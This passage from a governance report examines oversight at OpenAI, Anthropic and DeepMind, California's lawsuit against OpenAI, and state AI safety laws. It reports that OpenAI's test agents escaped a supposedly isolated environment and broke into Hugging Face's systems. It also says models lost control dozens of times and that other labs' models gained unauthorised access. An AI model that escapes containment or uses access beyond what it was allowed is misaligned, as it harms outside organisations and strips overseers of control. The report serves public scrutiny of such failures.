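Several other conditions help the attorneys general monitor OpenAI. In California, senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's mission or control, and advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI therefore could not lawfully drop its mission as quietly as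 xAI dropped its benefit status.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, judged the result much better than OpenAI's first plan but worse than the old structure in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). In its analysis, the attorneys general could step in if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because the committee's members are directors of a charity and so owe duties that the state can enforce.

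The coalition's main worry about the committee's powers was that nobody outside OpenAI can read them in full. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board document that sets them out in detail, and the conditions leave the scope of "safety and security" largely open. That scope surely includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, but it might not include cutting a safety team's computing power, which Jan Leike complained about in 2024.

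Employees are not parties to the memorandum, and it gives them no right to take a warning to the committee, to receive an answer, or to keep their jobs afterwards.

### Two requests for delay

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC, testified at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay." He said the committee had also held up models on many other occasions by asking questions or requesting more data before a final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quoted the testimony in a September report, adds that Kolter described no pushback when the committee used its authority.

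This is the best evidence so far that a body whose authority comes from OpenAI's mission has changed a commercial decision before any harm occurred, but it is thin. The public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long they were delayed or what worried the committee. The committee had its powers before October 2025, so one or both requests may predate the conditions. OpenAI also had good reason to want that jury to hear about an active committee.

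The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asked for little. A company can easily agree to a two-week delay, particularly if its engineers had more testing to do anyway. A halt of several months, with a competitor's model already on sale, would test the committee's authority far better, and there is no sign that the committee has tried to impose one.

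The informal delays may matter more to safety staff than the formal ones. A manager who expects the committee to ask for certain test results has a reason to run the tests, much as a manager at the Corps who expects a lawsuit has a reason to count the fish. A researcher who wants those tests can say, "Kolter's committee will ask for this." It is unknown whether anyone at OpenAI has used that argument, or whether a warning from staff led to either of the formal requests.

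### The committee's staff and independence

The SSC's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grants and general operations. The nonprofit also had no chief executive yet.

A committee without staff depends on the company's managers for information and largely for its interpretation. If managers send the committee 300 pages of test results a week before a launch, a capable director can ask good questions about them but cannot rerun a test and may not notice that one is missing.

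Under the conditions, the company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. If the SSC has no staff, the nonprofit's directors cannot easily blame the company, because they have the right to insist that it provide some.

The nonprofit's directors may be slow to insist because most of them also run the company. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts nine of the 11 on the company's board. These nine must balance investors' interests against the mission on most business questions but ignore investors entirely on safety questions. The conditions require them to take annual training on the difference. Only the SSC's chair has to stay off the company's board, so every other member could be a director of the company the committee oversees.

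In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain also feared that a financial incentive might bias the SSC's decisions toward speed, because the nonprofit will receive additional shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Other stockholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, but a director who repeatedly sided with caution might still worry about being removed.

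Some of the conflicts are personal. According to the *Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the AI chip maker Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California, and Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held stock in Cerebras. These ties make it harder for outsiders to trust that the directors are independent, which they more or less have to do because the committee's work is secret. The ties do not prove that money has swayed a safety decision.

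The conditions gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 it added two executives from banking and finance, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, so neither appointment met the requirement. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board alone. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, helped develop the now standard method of training AI models on human feedback and is one of the best-known researchers in AI safety.

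The *Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment may have been a public relations move, since OpenAI was under heavy criticism over safety that month. Whatever the motive, he can read a technical report critically and owes nothing to the company's investors. He and Kolter hold only two of the board's 11 votes, though. Nonprofit-only directors could therefore ask their colleagues awkward questions and explain the answers to the attorneys general, but they could not win a vote of the full board by themselves.

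### The committee's part in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face discovered the intrusion.

OpenAI has said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish in its September report whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that preceded the attack.

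Some of those decisions are public. On June 27, OpenAI employees responding to suspicious activity traced it to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed this kind of testing three days later. Engineers and their managers make these decisions within hours or days, and a committee of part-time directors would not normally hear of them unless someone had a duty to report them.

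The conditions do little to create that duty. Kolter is entitled to the information the company's directors regularly receive, and to anything else they receive about safety and security. If managers do not tell the directors that a test has gone wrong, the conditions do not entitle him to hear about it, so the SSC may never receive a warning that it has the power to act on. The problem was different at the Atomic Energy Commission before the Calvert Cliffs ruling, when its boards could ignore warnings they had received.

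The committee's best-known power, over releases, was also of no use here because the models did the damage during testing. The SSC's authority also covers development, so OpenAI may have needed the committee's approval to resume the tests on July 7. The contract that would settle the question is not public.

Not For Private Gain argues that the incident raises doubts about whether OpenAI considers only its mission when it makes safety decisions. The doubts are reasonable, but the rule forbids directors to weigh profit, so employees who restarted a test because they underestimated the danger would not have broken it. The coalition reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's case the most serious. Those companies have different structures, which suggests that poor containment was an industry-wide weakness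 rather than one peculiar to OpenAI's board.

The coalition asked OpenAI to explain the committee's role in its first annual report on the mission, due around the end of October. The coalition wanted to know when managers had informed the committee and what the committee had done in response.

### Three dismissals and a letter

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, an independent research group that OpenAI had asked to audit it.

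In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but gave no details, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026). On October 9 the company wrote on X that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

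The three gave separate explanations. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues say in a letter published on October 8 that she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department did not remove it, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

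Balesni had been working with other AI companies on a joint commitment to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow their reasoning well enough to spot problems. According to the letter, he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three denied being the source of a press report about the design of OpenAI's next model.

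Wang accepts that she opened the email, and Korbak accepts that he was in close contact with METR, but the two sides dispute whether the rules allowed these actions. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented and says that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". Someone with access to the messages could compare them with the policies in force that week and probably reach a fair conclusion. OpenAI has not published enough for an outsider to do this, though it may have legitimate reasons, such as the privacy of the people involved and the confidentiality of METR's work.

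In their letter, the three told the SSC that it is responsible for safety at OpenAI, that close work with outside experts is itself a safety mechanism, and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do such work. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors access similar to an employee's, to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company. They also wanted written rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, but did not ask for their jobs back.

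None of the three bodies that received the letter appears to have replied publicly. The company replied publicly, agreeing with the recommendations but standing by the dismissals. The SSC may have looked into the matter privately, but the conditions do not require it to answer employees, and it is debatable whether a dismissal is a safety decision.

There is a decent case that this dismissal was a safety matter, because removing an auditor's main contact soon after a serious incident could affect what the auditor learns. If it was, the company's directors could consider only the mission in deciding it. But every company has to be able to discipline people who mishandle confidential information, and at an AI developer a leak can itself be a security risk. If the committee reviewed every disputed dismissal on the safety team, it would soon become an employment tribunal, and it does not seem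 to have enough staff for its current work.

A German data protection officer in the same position could have made the company show just cause in court, and a Boeing inspector could have complained to the Labor Department. The three researchers may have had rights under ordinary employment or whistleblower law, but the mission only gave them someone to write to. The employees who won Altman's return in 2023 could threaten to leave, but the three researchers had already left.

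The dismissals may also have weakened the SSC, because a committee with few or no staff of its own needs employees willing to bring it bad news. Even a justified dismissal can discourage them if the company does not explain it. Wang warned remaining colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next", though outsiders cannot tell how many believed her.

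### California's lawsuit

By then Bonta's office had also opened a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, and it served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in the San Francisco court that the conditions name for disputes.

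The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws on its title page. One prohibits unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public about a business's practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers or obstructs the community. A factory that pollutes a river is a traditional example.

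Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. He says the company ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks before the attack and broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations.

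In the opening paragraphs, where the state summarises its case, Bonta accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This is close to what the 2025 conditions forbid, but he presents it as the cause of a nuisance, not as a breach of an agreement, and he does not mention the conditions, the SSC or the mission there. Both laws on the title page apply to businesses generally, so he could have brought much the same case against an AI company that had never been a charity.

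He probably had practical reasons for relying on them. To enforce the conditions, he might have to prove that directors weighed profits in a safety decision or that the SSC neglected its duty, and most of the evidence would be in board papers. To prove a nuisance or a deception, he can start with an attack that OpenAI has acknowledged and with what it told the public. Charity law is also poorly suited to getting compensation or penalties from the business, because the charity owns a large part of it.

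The complaint also raises doubts about how well the conditions kept the state informed. OpenAI had agreed to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations in regular meetings. Bonta now says the company answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, the meetings had not given the state the information it most wanted, and the subpoenas produced little.

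The suit does not prevent Bonta from enforcing the conditions later. In the memorandum he reserved all his rights, and he promised not to object to the restructuring only if OpenAI had told him every material fact. Groups in the EyesOnOpenAI coalition had already urged him to revisit the agreement before the company goes public. The Economic Security Project, which published their request, wanted him to examine whether the nonprofit's governance provides independent oversight.

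OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said it would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta lend some support to the point about other labs, but that point answers the charge of deception less well, because the charge depends on what OpenAI itself had promised.

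That charge could help safety staff even before a judgment. A researcher who objects to running a test without monitoring can now tell the manager, "We have told the public that we monitor these tests, and the state is suing us over that." That warning is more concrete than an appeal to the benefit of humanity. Staff have also already contributed to the case. In the complaint, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", much as the environmental groups in the Westway case relied on federal biologists' data.

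Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. An order about future testing would come too late for Hugging Face, but it would give OpenAI's safety staff written requirements that management could not rewrite, and a judge could punish the company for disobeying them.

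## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the company's directors. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, built this safeguard into the company's stock. Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general set conditions for it. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trust cannot halt a release itself and can only choose, remove and advise the people who could.

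### How the trust works

Most trusts exist for particular people. A parent might leave money in trust for a child, who can go to court if the trustee squanders it. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, which serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. The Long-Term Benefit Trust shares Anthropic's purpose, which is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". Anthropic adopted that phrase shortly after its founding, and its 2021 certificate of incorporation referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026).

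The trust serves a purpose rather than beneficiaries who could sue, so someone else must be able to enforce it against the trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can do so, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. They mention no such right for employees or the public, so a safety researcher who thought the trustees were neglecting the mission would probably have no claim.

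The trustees' power comes from Class T shares, which let them elect and remove certain directors. The trust now holds a single Class T share with no economic rights, so the trustees gain nothing if Anthropic's stock rises. They could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic must also notify them before certain major changes to the company or its business.

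Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company may withhold some of it, such as customers' confidential data.

If the trustees learned of a release they considered reckless, they could advise against it. If the board ignored them, they could replace their directors with people willing to overrule the chief executive, but that could take weeks. When Anthropic announced the trust, it wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The company's 2026 filing for its stock market listing explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals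 who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

### A majority after seventeen months

The trust was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, until May 2024. By November 2024 the company had raised enough money to entitle the trust to three of the five board seats. The trustees added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025 and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February 2026.

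On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the company's board. Anthropic wrote that his appointment gave trust-appointed directors a majority of the seven-member board. The trustees had been entitled to a majority for about seventeen months. They may have taken that long because they were searching carefully or because they were content with the existing board.

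The trustees changed faster than the board. Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano left the following April. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that two more of the original five had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. By October he was no longer among the trustees listed in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

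The four trustees on that list were Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

None of these trustees made a career in AI safety, though they are capable and Bernanke has more experience than most people with institutions in crisis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A researcher with a technical warning would first have to explain to most of the trustees why it mattered.

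### The stockholders' power to override the trust

Stockholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if enough of them agree. Anthropic did not publish the thresholds when it announced the trust. Zach Stein-Perlman of the website AI Lab Watch later obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware and quoted the thresholds in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could use either of two routes, and both became harder in November 2025.

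| Votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First route: founders' voting common stock | majority | 75% |
| and Series A preferred stock, from the 2021 funding round | majority | 50% |
| and all other voting preferred stock | majority | 75% |
| Second route: all voting stock together, without Class T | 75% | 85% |

If holders of 80 percent of the votes had wanted to strip the trust of its board seats after it blocked a profitable product, they would have had enough votes for the second route in October 2025 but not a month later.

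Amending the certificate to change the trust's powers also required the votes of 75 percent of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to agree. It was less clear whether the same requirement applied to the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published when Stein-Perlman wrote.

Critics argued that the trust might be powerless. If stockholders can take away the trustees' powers, the trustees have reason to avoid angering them, so the override could restrain the trustees even if stockholders never use it. Some critics also feared that Amazon and Google, which had invested billions of dollars, might control enough votes to override the trust.

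Morley and colleagues describe the override as a failsafe for stockholders against the trustees' actions. No AI company had tried such a trust, and the five trustees, who choose their own successors, could use their power badly. The thresholds rise because experience with the trust accumulates while the technology becomes more dangerous. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wrote that it is rare "to get something like this right on the first try".

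The designers have the stronger argument about the numbers, since an 85 percent threshold is very hard to reach. Amazon and Google turned out to hold non-voting shares. After learning more about who owned the stock, Stein-Perlman also tentatively concluded that the thresholds were reasonable. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement or let someone independent read it. That seems a modest request, since Anthropic cites the trust as evidence of its good intentions.

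Two lesser-known rules also limited what the trust's directors could do. Under a March 2025 version of the certificate, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had an extra vote to break ties on the board, unless he had a conflict of interest. Some decisions listed in a separate agreement with investors could require the support of either the investors' director or 61 percent of the board. Three directors out of five (60 percent) or four out of seven (57 percent) would fall short of that threshold, so the trust's directors could hold a majority and still lack the votes for certain decisions, possibly including dismissing the chief executive.

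### Founders' and employees' votes after the listing

Preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company goes public, so Anthropic's listing in November 2026 probably made the old thresholds obsolete. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for prospective investors, describes the new arrangement.

The trust keeps its Class T share and the right to elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control a Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Together, the trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board. As Lichtenberg explains, the Class F share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days, while the Class T share has no expiry date.

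Anthropic also created Class E stock for employees other than the founders. It has no economic value and carries votes only on "certain limited matters". Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

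If he is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal say in whether the trust keeps its power. None of the analysts or researchers in the earlier cases had such a say over the bodies meant to support them. A founder who wanted to weaken the trust would need the employees' agreement, which they might refuse or readily give. Class E stock therefore protects the trust only while most employees trust the trustees more than the founders. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, about nine-tenths of the staff sided with him against the board that was supposed to protect the mission.

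### Reporting a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy

The trust does very little for an individual employee. Its published rules give employees no way to bring it a complaint and no right to an answer. An employee still has reason to put a warning in writing, because the trustees may ask the company for documents, but someone has to tell the trustees that there is something to ask for.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives staff a more direct channel. In version 2.0, from October 2024, the company promised a process for staff to report possible breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. It also promised to protect those staff from retaliation and to investigate their reports. Complaints about the officer's conduct would go to one or more directors, and the officer would regularly update the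 board on substantial cases.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became the Responsible Scaling Officer that month. He understands the technology far better than most compliance officers would. But he also helps write the policy and decide whether a model meets it, and he is one of the seven founders behind the Class F share. An employee who thinks the founders are rushing a release may hesitate to tell one of them, even anonymously, if only four people know about the test that raised the concern.

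The trustees did not receive these reports. However, the same version of the policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to send the board and the trust their reasons for going ahead with a model that needed a formal capability assessment, along with feedback from staff. An objection written during that review could therefore reach the trustees without its author contacting them.

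Little is publicly known about the channel's use. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had broken its own policy in small ways during the first year, for example by finishing a set of evaluations three days late. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it did not say that an employee's report had revealed them. There appears to be no public case of such a report delaying or changing a release. The channel may work without publicity, there may have been little to report, or staff may not use it.

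Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Some of its severance agreements included non-disparagement terms until 2024, when Anthropic began removing them and announced that it would not enforce the old ones against people who spoke about safety.

### Dropping the promise to stop

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quoted Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that the real test of Anthropic's structure will come when public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic had already faced two such tests in one week that February, while the trust's appointees still made up only half the board.

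Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic not to train or release models beyond certain capability levels until it had suitable safeguards, even if that meant stopping while competitors continued. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Kaplan told TIME that stopping training while rivals pressed ahead would not help anyone. TIME also reported that the new policy commits Anthropic to a delay only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

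Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. These reports could help outsiders catch a misleading claim, and a researcher can ask whether a planned release matches the latest report.

But staff lost their best argument for a halt. A researcher could once tell an executive, "We said we would stop at this point, and we don't have the safeguards." The executive can now reply that a competitor is level with Anthropic, so the conditions for a delay do not apply. Kaplan's reasoning may still be right, since the world may be no safer if one careful developer stops and three careless ones continue. OpenAI's Charter contains a similar argument for staying at the cutting edge, and executives can use it to defend almost any release.

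Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees should therefore have seen the revision in advance, but their advice does not appear to be public, and neither they nor the directors they had appointed are known to have objected. The trust could not easily have blocked the change through the board, because if its three appointees had opposed the change and the other three directors had supported it, Amodei could have broken the tie under the 2025 certificate.

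Anthropic's six-week wait after the listing showed that it has not ruled out pausing. Its executives made that decision, and the trust is not known to have asked for it. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow the most advanced development only together with the rest of the industry.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

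The other test concerned the US military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In July 2025, Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department. The department later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On February 26, two days after the company published its new policy, Amodei wrote that it could not "in good conscience" agree.

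In response, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses against suppliers with links to hostile countries. Military contractors also faced pressure to drop Claude. In a court filing that March, Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

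Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 (Allmind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*), a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic requested a rehearing in October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood as of mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

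The dispute did not cripple the company. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. Nobody could have known that in February, so the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept a large commercial risk for a principle. The refusal may also have helped the company recruit people and win customers who shared its view.

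The refusal is weaker evidence for the trust. The trustees are not known to have voted, issued a statement or advised the company on the matter. Amodei announced and defended the decision himself. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation made it easier for directors to support him, but they could equally have supported a chief executive who accepted the Pentagon's terms. Within three days, the same leaders, under the same charter, gave up one commitment because of competition and kept another under heavy government pressure. Safety staff trying to predict the next such decision would learn more from studying the founders than the trust.

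### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he was worried about unsafe development practices and about people underestimating what AI can do. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

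Jacob Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his equity was due to vest (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Anthropic went public about ten weeks after he resigned. This timing makes it harder to dismiss his warning as a bid for money, though it does not show that he was right about the danger.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His reply suggests that senior staff at Anthropic feel able to criticise the company publicly while employed there. A few weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, which gave its staff less reason to feel able to do the same, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

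Coxon is not known to have taken his concerns to the Responsible Scaling Officer or the trust first. Neither was well suited to his complaint. The reporting channel is for breaches of Anthropic's policy, but he objected to AI companies, including his own, racing to build a technology they might not be able to control. A company can follow its policy fully and still race, particularly after removing the promise to stop. The trustees' purpose is broad enough to cover the problem, but they cannot slow OpenAI or Google. Congress could, and some members responded to Coxon by calling for new rules.

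His resignation therefore had more visible effect than anything the trust has done in public, though it ended his influence inside the company.

### DeepMind's failed attempt at independence

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock at the time of the listing, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Google holds Anthropic shares that carry no ordinary votes. It had been much less willing to give up control of its own AI laboratory, DeepMind.

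Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee its technology. The board's membership and decisions never became public. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that one of their proposals was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in April 2021.

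The founders of DeepMind and Anthropic wanted similar things but negotiated at different times. Anthropic wrote an early version of its trust into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021, so investors who disliked the idea could decline to invest. DeepMind's founders had already sold their company to Google when they asked for independence. They also depended on Google's money, and Google had little reason to keep funding a laboratory it would no longer control. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off a debt of about £1.1 billion that year.

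DeepMind's employees later had to rely on promises that Google could change on its own. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, TIME reported that August. They argued the contracts conflicted with Google's published AI principles, and asked for a new governance body to prevent military use of their work. Several signatories told TIME they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google revised those principles, removing its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

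## AI safety laws that make company policies binding

Anthropic could drop its promise to stop, and Google could drop its pledge on weapons, because each company had written its own promise and nobody outside the company could enforce it. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer still writes its own framework and can change it, but it breaks state law if it doesn't follow the version in force.

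### What SB 53 requires

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, outside testing, and the risks of models the company uses internally. The law does not set the thresholds or prescribe the safeguards, and a company could lawfully write that it will hire outside testers whenever it finds them useful.

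A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An executive who finds a rule inconvenient can't just ignore it, but may therefore be able to change it, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later.

With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It sends summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public does not see them.

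Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, so the angling club that could challenge a dam under the National Environmental Policy Act could not sue under SB 53. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill's amendments. SB 53 does not expressly let a judge stop a release, but the attorney general might seek such an order under the state's unfair competition law, which he has already used against OpenAI.

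### Who may report a breach, and to whom

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include someone being injured because a developer lost control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Most safety researchers at a large developer would probably qualify. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, so they are not covered. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

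Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

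The second ground is easier to use. If a company's framework requires a test before release and a manager skips it, a researcher can report that without having to show that the model is dangerous.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each user monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This burden of proof would have helped the Boeing inspectors who could not prove why they had missed a raise.

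SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists, outside auditors or other AI companies. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, an outside auditor. The law would not clearly have protected those conversations.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits might reveal broken commitments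 that employees were afraid to report.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission enforces. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

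OpenAI wrote the current version of its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), five months before California passed SB 53. On May 28, 2026, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identified as its framework under the California law. When it announced the second document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

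The two differ on the points that matter most to someone who wants to stop a project:

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (binding in California) |
| --- | --- | --- |
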